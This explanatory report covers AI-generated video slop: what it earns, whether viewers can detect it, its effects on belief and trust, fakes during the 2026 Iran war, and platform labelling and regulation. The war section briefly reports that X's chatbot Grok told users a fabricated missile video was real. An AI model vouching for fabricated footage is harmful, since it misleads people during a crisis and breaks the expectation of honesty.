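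The costs are low enough to make that worthwhile. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the TikTok clips cost between $8,100 and $25,800 in total to make, or about 80 cents to $2.50 each at 2025 prices. Individual makers would have spent between $1 and $1,237 over the month.

### The $117 million estimate

The most quoted figure for slop income comes from Kapwing's study of the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country, about 15,000 in all. It found 278 channels that posted only AI slop. Together they had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers and earned about $117 million a year, according to Down (2025), in *Going down the tubes*. Kapwing did not see any of the channels' accounts. It took the earnings from Social Blade, a website that estimates them from public view counts:

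revenue = (views ÷ 1,000) × rate per 1,000 views

Social Blade estimates a range of earnings for each channel, and Kapwing used the midpoint. For Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, the midpoint was $4,251,500 a year. The channel had 2.07 billion views, which implies $2.05 per thousand views. Across all 278 channels, the rate is $1.86 per thousand views and the average estimated income is about $421,000 a year, a tenth of Bandar Apna Dost's.

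The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed earnings per view. Advertisers pay far more to reach viewers in some countries than in others, and several of the largest slop audiences are in countries such as Pakistan and Egypt. Earnings also depend on video length, because YouTube pools the advertising money from Shorts and divides it by views, whereas a longer video earns from the advertisements shown with it. YouTube does not disclose how many of a channel's views earned anything, and channels outside its payment programme earn nothing from advertising. The estimate also uses a running total of 63 billion views to arrive at $117 million for a single year. Kapwing notes that most of the videos were only a few months old, so this is a smaller problem than it would be for established channels.

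Makers who have disclosed their pay seem to earn much less per view. Davis's network gets about 60 million views a month and earns $40,000 to $60,000, or 67 cents to $1 per thousand views, even though it includes long documentaries. Garilao had nearly 500 million total views by the time of his interview. If he had earned his best month's $9,000 every month for two years, he would have made $216,000, or about 43 cents per thousand.

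The 63 billion views would be worth $27 million at Garilao's rate of 43 cents per thousand, and $42 million to $63 million at Davis's rates. Two makers are too few to generalize from, and a channel with many American viewers could earn more. Still, $117 million may be two to four times too high for these channels' advertising income. It could be too low as a total for the slop business, because it leaves out smaller channels, other platforms, sponsorship and sales.

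Even 43 cents per thousand views can support mass production. At the cheapest 2026 price of 5 cents a second, a minute of AI video costs $3 to generate. A video that reaches 100,000 views, as the Chinese makers' successful clips could, would earn $43. That would cover the cost of generating 14 one-minute videos, even if the other 13 had no viewers.

### What the platforms gain

Platforms sell advertising while people keep scrolling, whether a person or a machine made the video. YouTube's Shorts play automatically, and its ranking system favours clips that people don't swipe away in the first two or three seconds, according to Search Engine Journal. A strange AI image can hold someone's attention that long even if the video isn't worth finishing. For longer videos, which viewers must choose to click, YouTube relies more on satisfaction surveys and other feedback. Li and Banks add that recommendation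 systems treat a like or a share as a request for more like it, which leaves users responsible for keeping slop out of their feeds.

These incentives are older than AI video. A campaigner quoted by Fortune (2026) said YouTube's design hooks people into spending more time on the platform in ways that have little to do with AI.

Slop could also reduce what a platform pays out. Jim Louderback, who edits a newsletter about online creators, assumed that YouTube passes about $41 of every $100 of video advertising revenue to creators. If 30% of viewing moved to AI content that did not qualify for payment, creators' share would fall to $29 and YouTube's would rise from $59 to $71. This scenario requires YouTube to keep showing ads on AI videos without sharing the revenue. Many AI channels are still paid, although *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube has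 stopped paying for AI-generated music.

Advertisers could also cancel out the gain. In Louderback's example, a fall of about 17% in advertising revenue would leave YouTube no better off. Raptive, a company that sells advertising for online publishers, surveyed 3,000 American adults and found that people were 14% less likely to consider buying a product advertised beside content they believed to be AI-made. The survey did not measure sales, and Raptive's clients compete with slop. No public platform-wide data shows that slop has reduced human creators' pay per view.

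YouTube's owner, Google, also profits from supplying the tools, so it can earn money both when someone generates a clip and when someone else watches it. It charges outside makers per second of video to use its generators. YouTube began adding these generators to its own app in 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a fast version of Veo 3 for the Shorts camera.

### Sora and Vibes

OpenAI and Meta built feeds made entirely of AI video. OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and closed it on 26 April 2026. The app grew to about a million users, then fell to about 500,000, while costing around $1 million a day, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by The Decoder. That is about $2 a day for each remaining user, far more than a social feed would probably earn from advertising. OpenAI also faced copyright problems, and staff worried that low-quality clips made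 to attract attention would damage its brand.

OpenAI dropped Sora because its rival Anthropic was gaining ground, and it moved its limited computing power to coding, business and agent products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that the Sora team went to work on robotics and on world models, which simulate physical environments. OpenAI objected to the cost of AI video, not to AI video itself, and by October 2026 it was planning to revive Sora, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

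OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that he had made himself "addicted to TikTok" to learn how it worked while the company was building Sora. He deleted the app after scrolling for three hours one Saturday, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026).

Meta launched its AI video feed, Vibes, in September 2025. It suggests prompts, so a user can publish a clip in a few taps. In a review the following month, *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether the TikTok model could work when nearly everyone involved was a bot. Vibes has outlasted its first rival, but there are few good public figures on its audience. Its survival is weak evidence of popularity, because Meta can fund an unprofitable feed from its advertising business.

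### The defence that people like it

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, compared generative AI to the synthesizer in music. He said that a video's share of AI content made it neither better nor worse, and that it mattered more that a human had made it. He still promised to reduce slop in his annual letter for 2026. Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president for generative AI products, expected AI accounts to exist on Meta's platforms much as human accounts do.

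Garilao's nearly 600,000 subscribers are fair evidence for this defence, because people choose to subscribe. His cartoons also fit Mohan's description, because he writes the jokes. Views on an autoplaying feed are weaker evidence. *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That* (Nishal, Sax and Kieslich, 2026) also objects that defenders of slop neglect the social and technical systems in which people come across it.

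Sora gives some idea of demand for AI video when people have to seek it out. Half its users left within months, though many may have come only out of curiosity. Deezer's customers, who rarely get AI music unless they look for it, also choose very little of it. Many people evidently enjoy an AI clip that appears among other videos, but few have yet shown that they want a service devoted to them.

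## What do slop and fabricated video do to the people who see them?

Critics blame AI slop and fabricated video for false beliefs, distrust of genuine footage, bad health and science information, harm to young children and lost income for human creators. Researchers have run experiments on belief and trust, but the evidence on health, children and income consists mostly of counts of videos and views. These counts show how many people could have been harmed, but not how many were.

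### Can people tell AI video from real video?

Most viewers do only a little better than chance at telling realistic AI clips from real footage. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults each watched 18 short, silent clips. Half were real, and half were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. All showed ordinary scenes, and each AI clip had a real counterpart on the same topic, although nobody saw both. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly. They recognised 61.5% of the AI clips and 63.5% of the real ones, so they had no strong leaning towards either answer.

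People also judged their own skill poorly. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants who were more certain of their answers than their accuracy justified also said they were more likely to share the clips with family or friends. Their rating was about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of excess certainty. For clips they took to be AI, though, participants with more excess certainty said they were less likely to share. The experiment cannot show that overconfidence causes sharing, because participants rated their certainty and their likelihood of sharing each clip at the same time.

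How well people recognise AI video depends a good deal on how it was made. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people judged whether 36 silent clips were real or AI. They recognised 79% of clips that software had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description, which is worse than guessing. There were only six clips of each kind, and designers had picked the best of several attempts. On average, participants answered "AI" for 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, so they answered "real" slightly more than half the time, although Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume a clip is AI.

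Fabricated news is even harder to recognise when it is made with the newest commercial tools. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies and gave the opening frame of each clip to nine video generators, as a hoaxer might. Their 20 reviewers recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators, 52.9% of those from commercial ones, and 40.7% of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Five set-ups of specialised detection models caught 46% of fakes on average, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated sharing the videos on social media.

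| Study | Participants | Clips | AI clips recognised | Real clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 973 | Everyday scenes | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 87 | Film, history and nature | 57% | 64% |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 | Wars, disasters and other crises | 60.3% | 77.2% |

People did better in an older test, *FakeParts* (2025). Its 80 participants were right 75.3% of the time, but many of the clips were real videos that software had partly altered, sometimes with an obvious change of style.

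These experiments make viewers' suspicions look more reliable than they would be in an ordinary feed, because about half the clips were fake. The chance that a clip someone suspects really is AI depends on how common AI clips are:

chance = (a × s) / (a × s + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of AI clips in the feed, s is the share of AI clips that the viewer recognises, and f is the share of real clips that the viewer wrongly suspects. With Xue and colleagues' error rates and a feed in which 20% of clips are AI, the chance that a suspected clip is AI is about 30%, so about seven in ten suspicions would fall on real footage. This calculation applies only to clips that look real, because actual feeds also contain obviously artificial clips, such as talking fruit.

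### Does a fake change what people believe?

Mistaking an AI cat for a real one has little consequence. Political fakes matter more, but viewers also examine them more closely. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and three colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants watched a genuine political speech. Others watched a deepfake of either Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters or Sybrand Buma, a moderate Dutch Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

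Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe the clips but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week, and the Pelosi clip did not make Americans more sympathetic to the riot. The clips had visible glitches and used voice actors, so more convincing fakes might have a larger effect.

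Pooled experiments suggest that people have grown warier of AI pictures and video. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*. In the more recent studies, participants were more sceptical of deepfakes and other false images but found AI-written falsehoods more credible. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the panel's researchers, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), therefore regard text as the bigger danger. They also note that most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, and that generators improve faster than researchers can publish. Greater wariness also doesn't mean that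 people are better at spotting fakes, since a viewer who doubts every video will reject real ones too.

Prior beliefs often matter more than the quality of the fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines replies to an AI-generated recording that circulated during Sudan's civil war. Only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility of AI. Another 16.4% accepted the recording as genuine but disputed the poster's account of it. People mostly distrusted the post, usually because it clashed with their politics.

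### Fakes in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented test of AI video in a crisis. By 1 April the news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks of false claims about the war, according to *What's real anymore?* (Chopra, 2026). Between a fifth and a quarter of the claims used AI. BBC Verify reported that AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images drew hundreds of millions of views in the war's first days.

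A post on X falsely showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing. After twenty hours it had 10 million views and no correction. A Community Note, a correction that X's users write and vote on, appeared a few hours later, after the post had passed 12 million views. X's chatbot, Grok, told users that a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv was real. Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fabricated video of such an attack.

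X's head of product said 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to earn money from the platform. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that X pays $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, 12 million qualifying views would earn $96 to $144, so making a living would take a great many viral posts, although Graham calls viral AI content a "money printer".

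ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) traced two networks of about 20 X accounts each, whose posts drew more than a billion views in a month. That total, the most quoted number about the war's propaganda, covers everything the accounts posted, although Chopra's article describes them as accounts posting AI content. The larger network's most viewed post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The network's AI video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv, which carried a label, drew more than 11 million views, or about 1.4% of its 772 million total.

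These figures measure reach, and nobody surveyed the viewers. The twelve million views of a video of a falling skyscraper may come from people who panicked, people who laughed, and people who replayed it to look for the mistake.

### Doubt about genuine footage

The same war led many people to doubt real videos. On 12 March Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, gave a televised press briefing. Users shared a frame in which a trick of the light seemed to give him a sixth finger, and concluded that he was dead and that Israel was hiding it with an AI double. One such post drew nearly 5 million views. He then posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands, but doubters said his coffee should have spilled. An AI detection tool rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, although the café had its own photographs of the visit and a forensic company found no sign of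 manipulation.

The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, including uses by people denying it (Tuquero 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). The rumour drew on some fabricated material, such as an AI video of a man resembling Netanyahu on a heap of rubble, but also on a missed cabinet meeting and an interrupted television interview with the American treasury secretary. AI contributed mainly by giving believers a reason to reject the proof that he was alive.

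Once people know that video can be faked, they can dismiss inconvenient evidence as AI, an effect researchers call the liar's dividend. On the first day of the war, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI, but investigators later confirmed that it was authentic (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). An official Iranian account also posted a picture of a child's bloodied backpack from the school. AFP found that this picture was very likely AI-generated, which gives deniers an excuse to dismiss the rest of the evidence.

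Suspicion of AI fakes can directly harm real people. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced within Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when users of the social network Bluesky decided he was AI-generated. They thought so because his blanket had garbled English on it, a common flaw in cheap printed textiles. He spent hours arguing that he was real.

Experimental evidence for a general loss of trust is thinner than these stories suggest. In *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026), 100 people first watched either AI videos, clearly disclosed as AI, or videos made by people. Both groups then watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about the later clips, less confidence in their own judgement and less social connection. The design usefully separates the effect of seeing AI video from the effect of being deceived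 by it. But the sample is small, the answers are self-reports, and the experiment does not show whether the doubt lasts beyond the session. In an eye-tracking study, *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), people looked at videos differently when they thought the videos might be AI, whether or not they were, which supports the idea that suspicion alone has an effect.

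### False health information

The best source for a wider view of falsehoods on social media is SIMODS, a project that the non-profit Science Feedback leads with European fact-checkers. Its second measurement, in October 2025, covered six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Fact-checkers judged random samples of posts on subjects of public interest, weighted by how many people saw them, and recorded for the first time which false or misleading posts used AI images or video. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives the figures in the first two columns below, and the last column is their product.

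| Platform | False or misleading posts | Share of those with AI material | AI falsehoods as a share of all sampled posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1.1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The products are approximate, because the share with AI material seems to be a plain count of posts. They are also shares of posts on the chosen topics, and would be much lower for a feed full of football and recipes.

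Health accounted for 57% of the AI falsehoods on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. More and more of these videos impersonate a real doctor or invent one, which exploits the trust that patients normally have reason to place in doctors. The AI falsehoods in the sample drew about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok. Only 16.5% of the falsehoods carried a visible label.

Science Feedback also found that accounts with a poor record for accuracy get more interactions for their size than reliable ones, about 11 times as many per post on YouTube and twice as many on TikTok. This shows that false content holds attention, but not that viewers believed the posts or changed their treatment, and most of the false posts contained no AI. It also remains unclear whether viewers believed or acted on the biomedical teaching videos that Jones and colleagues examined.

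### The case that the fears are overblown

Sceptics argue that supply never limited the effect of falsehoods. Long before generative AI, there were more false stories online than anyone could read, and producing them more cheaply does not give people more time to read them or make more people want to believe them. People can also make a misleading war video by putting a new caption on an old one. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that during the war, people passed off footage from Ukraine and even from video games as new attacks. At least three-quarters of the false claims that AFP debunked did not involve AI.

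Sceptics add that most people see little false content, and that those who see a lot of it usually went looking for it. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues made this argument about misinformation in general in *Nature* in 2024. On this view, fakes mostly entertain or confirm the views of people who already agree with them. ISD reaches a similar conclusion about the Iranian networks, which it says aim to amuse audiences, not convince them. Realism may also matter less than people assume. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international politics, compared an AI-generated video with written versions of the same material, and the video did not provoke the strongest emotional reactions.

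Propaganda operations have had mixed results with AI text. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to the news site The Record. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Outlets and local collaborators helped spread the articles and documents, while the comments relied on volume alone. However, OpenAI was describing misuse of its own product and could see only the accounts it caught.

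Much of the reassuring evidence is from before 2025, when AI video was easier to spot. Brookings found that AI content did not derail the 2024 elections. About 1.5% of the notes people wrote for X's Community Notes that year mentioned AI, compared with 7 to 8% in early 2026. This is a rough measure of fakery because a note that mentions AI may be wrong, and the search terms included "bot", which people also use for ordinary automated accounts. Most notes still did not mention AI, but the growth is too large to ignore.

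The argument from demand also works less well in a crisis, because it depends on people being able to find the truth if they want it. In the first hours of an attack, reliable reports are scarce and millions of people are searching. A false evacuation alert can do harm even if people believe it for only an hour. Alimardani and Rigot report that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated in Iran in June 2025, when residents were trying to work out which warnings of bombing were real. They do not count how many people acted on a fake warning.

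Demand does not limit disbelief either. Many people want a reason to reject a real photograph of dead children or a real video of a leader they hope is dead, and AI gives them one for any picture. The sceptics have good evidence on political persuasion, where experiments find small or short-lived effects. They have a weaker answer to the liar's dividend, the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake, which only requires people to know that convincing fakes exist.

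### Young children

Slop was most common among children's videos in Kapwing's TikTok sample, but a count of videos does not measure how they affect the children who watch them.

Paediatricians' advice gives some reason for concern, though it is based on research on screens in general rather than on AI. The American Academy of Pediatrics has long told parents to choose high-quality programmes for toddlers and to watch with them. A counting lesson whose numbers don't match the cookies on screen fails that standard, and a parent who leaves a child with an autoplaying feed cannot choose what the child sees.

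The measured effects on children come from studies of ordinary cartoons. In 2011 the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson randomly assigned 60 four-year-olds to nine minutes of a fast-paced, fantastical cartoon, a slower educational one, or drawing. The children who watched the fast cartoon then did worse on tests of self-control and planning. In later experiments, Lillard and colleagues found that impossible events, more than speed, accounted for the difference. AI videos for children are full of impossible events, so the result may well apply to them too. But the children were tested minutes after viewing, so these experiments cannot show whether a year of such videos slows development. To test that, researchers would have to assign families to AI-made or human-made cartoons on the same subjects and compare what the children had learned months later.

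### Human creators' income

Slop can cost human creators money even if nobody prefers it. Because YouTube pays for Shorts from a shared pool, a creator's income depends on everyone else's views:

income = pool × (creator's views ÷ all paid views)

How much income human creators lose to slop depends on how much it displaces other viewing, which public counts of videos and views do not measure. Suppose slop receives 20% of paid views. Human creators lose 20% of their income if viewers would otherwise have watched them and the pool of advertising revenue stays the same size, but they lose nothing if viewers watch slop in extra time and the advertisements beside it enlarge the pool in proportion.

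AI tracks make up 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, which suggests that they have displaced little human music so far, at least on a service that does not recommend them. Fraudulent plays can also take royalties from the pool that pays musicians, even when nobody is listening. A designer who loses a commission because a client generated the picture suffers a different loss, which would happen even if nobody posted slop.

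Viewers' mistakes may also hurt human creators. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI, and earlier research that the study cites finds that people value content less when it is labeled as AI-made. A wildlife photographer with an unusually good shot could lose viewers who suspect it is AI, even if no AI clips compete for their attention.

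## Do labels, removal and loss of ad money reduce AI slop?

Reliable labels would help viewers who cannot tell AI video from real footage, and photographers whose genuine work attracts suspicion. The large platforms now label a lot of AI content, but they miss most realistic fakes on sensitive subjects. Even when a fake carries a warning, the warning only partly cancels its influence. Closing channels and withholding advertising money affect the slop business more directly, but there is little public evidence of how much slop they prevent.

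### How a post gets its label

The most dependable labels start with a provenance signal that the AI generator writes into the file. The main standard, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group), attaches a cryptographically signed record of the tool, the author and later edits, which a platform can read to add a label automatically. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a screenshot removes this record, and that sharing the file through a service that does not support the standard can remove it too. An invisible watermark such as Google's SynthID is harder to lose because it is part of the picture itself, but only software designed to detect its pattern can read it.

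If a file carries no signal, the platform can run software that looks for traces of AI in the image. These detectors work less well on images from generators they were not trained on and on compressed copies. In August 2026 Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, looked for AI detectors from thirteen companies, found detectors from six of them, and fooled all but one.

The last route is disclosure by the person who posts. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require it for realistic AI video, though Instagram's rule does not cover still images. X offers a label but does not require anyone to use it.

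Labels can also be wrong. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, compared the rules of 40 platforms and found that TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube barred users from removing automatic labels. Only one of the three let users appeal. Some creators who avoid AI regard a mistaken label as a "scarlet letter", according to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026). YouTube has since introduced its own detection system and lets creators remove the labels that system adds, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

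### The September 2026 audit

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, is the fullest test of these methods and covers Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In late August 2026 the researchers used new accounts to collect 10,722 image and video posts. About three-quarters came from searches for 15 sensitive keywords, such as "war", "migrants" and "police", and the rest came from searches for five AI keywords, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai".

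Three of the researchers then coded 500 of the posts by hand, 125 from each platform. They first looked for clear signs that a post was generated or altered. They then asked whether it met the EU's definition of a deepfake, which covers content that realistically shows something that exists or plausibly could, and that people might take for genuine. They answered as a viewer with little digital experience would after watching once at normal speed.

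The researchers found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from sensitive searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) carried an AI label. With so few posts, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 47%. On X and YouTube, the researchers could not tell automatic labels from ones that posters added, so the 33% seems to include both. The platforms' own detection may therefore have caught fewer than a third of these deepfakes.

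The 59 deepfakes with a view count had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million. Some of them came from the AI searches, so these figures do not describe the unlabelled fakes alone. Two to four weeks later, the platforms or the posters had deleted only four deepfakes.

Labels were much more common on posts from the AI searches, perhaps because people who tag a clip "madewithai" are unlikely to want to hide its origin. Of all the AI-made or 3D-rendered posts in the sample, 58% had a label or some other visible mark. The coders will have missed the most convincing fakes, and nobody knows how often platforms label those. Five posts that the coders judged real or unclear carried an AI label.

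Labels may also be hard to find. In the full set of posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's appeared on screen. The others were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

In a cleaner test of automatic labelling, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September they posted each file to every platform that accepted it. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Two of the files, made with Luma, carried a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Without those files the rate was 34 of 52 (65%), so platforms missed about a third of the uploads that they had the means to recognise.

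Whether a file was labelled depended heavily on the combination of tool and platform. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, X missed everything from Adobe and from TikTok's sister app CapCut, and YouTube missed a video from X's Grok.

The researchers also downloaded their posts and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original signals. Marks that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read generally survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves an AI clip from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may therefore receive a file with no AI signal it can read.

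### Are platforms getting better?

Platforms labelled more test uploads in 2026 than in 2025. In an October 2025 test, Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos and reported that some platforms regularly failed to label output from their owners' tools. In a March 2026 test, it posted more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | March 2026, Indicator | September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues |
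|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

In October 2025 the overall labelling rate was 169 of 516, or 33%, and every platform except Instagram had improved by March. An easier choice of tools does not explain Instagram's later jump, since in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The jump may partly reflect how the researchers uploaded the files, because Indicator found that the upload device also affected the outcome.

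Companies mark AI content in different ways, which is part of the problem. In March, Meta's AI tool marked its images with a metadata field from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to the IPTC.

Audits of ordinary posts also suggest some progress. In June 2025 AI Forensics found labels or AI hashtags on about half of TikTok's AI posts and 23% of Instagram's, though the Instagram figure came from only 13 posts. Later that year it studied TikTok accounts that post in bulk and found that TikTok had labelled about 1% of their posts, while the creators had labelled 30%. In the September 2026 data, creators had added 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram, so a much larger share of labels is now automatic.

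### The law in the EU, China and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Under it, companies that provide generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it, and people and organisations that use a generator to make a deepfake must disclose this visibly (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). A similar disclosure duty covers some AI text on matters of public interest.

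Generators already on the market had four more months to comply. That period ended on 2 December, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* presented the duties as if they were new for everyone. The September uploads fell within this period, so they can serve as a baseline for judging the marking rule later.

The duty to disclose leaves out much of what people call slop. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026, content that defies nature generally falls outside the definition of a deepfake, so people who make talking-fruit content need not label it. The Act also exempts people who act in a purely personal capacity. Someone who posts for income would struggle to qualify, but viewers and platforms cannot easily tell who is earning. Providers of AI generators have a broader duty to mark output, which covers talking fruit too, but the mark helps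 viewers and platforms only if it survives the upload.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and public debate. It lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so, but does not make labels compulsory or describe what they should look like. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that labels stay attached when people re-share a post, which is difficult if platforms strip the signals.

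China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to both AI generators and the platforms that carry their output. Two Chinese video generators in the audit, Kling and HappyHorse, wrote the same AI marker into their metadata. The four audited platforms labelled HappyHorse's video in three of four uploads but Kling's files in only one of seven. A national labelling rule does little for viewers abroad unless foreign platforms read the marker.

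California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires clear disclosures for AI-generated images, video and audio. A 2025 amendment extends it to large platforms from January 2027 and bars them from knowingly removing standard provenance data, which would address the weakness that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also approved or prepared labelling rules.

### What a label does to belief

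Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe a fake. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. Labels of various kinds lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by only 0.14. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. Viewers evidently respond more to a warning about deception than to a note that AI made the picture.

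AI labels describe an image's origin, but viewers want to know whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had 1,354 people judge true and false news posts with AI or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as intended. But they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images. A hoaxer who puts a new caption on an old war photograph could therefore benefit even if every AI image is labelled correctly.

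Labels have even weaker effects on written material. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that, in a representative British sample of 3,861 people, a label made an article seem less accurate but changed little else. In an experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether readers believed that an AI or a human expert had written them, or had no information about the author.

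People who know a video is fake may still use it as evidence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the second, most participants watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance, and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession. Before watching, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read that this video was a deepfake. The table gives the share who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason.

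| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The control group's figure was 10.4%, so the specific warning removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence. Among the 47 people who had seen either warning and accepted that the video was fake, 44.7% still relied on it to judge Carter guilty. The real video's row shows that a false warning led many people to discount a genuine recording.

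Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a serious alternative explanation, that some participants may have treated the video as part of a story because Carter is fictional, much as a film audience accepts that a character is guilty although an actor plays him. The groups were also small (34 to 48 people each).

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) used larger groups, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. Those who had read a warning still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video. Even a warning combined with an introduction describing the witness as a convicted fraudster removed only about half of the effect. The politician was fictional too, so this study does not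 rule out the alternative explanation. The warning stayed on screen by itself for at least five seconds, so a small label in a busy feed probably does less.

### Why posters have reason not to disclose

Honest posters lose engagement when they disclose AI use. *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, by Sørensen, reports that Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer showed almost 700 people identical posts with different labels. For emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower when the post was labelled AI-generated and 24 points lower when it was labelled AI-enhanced. For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

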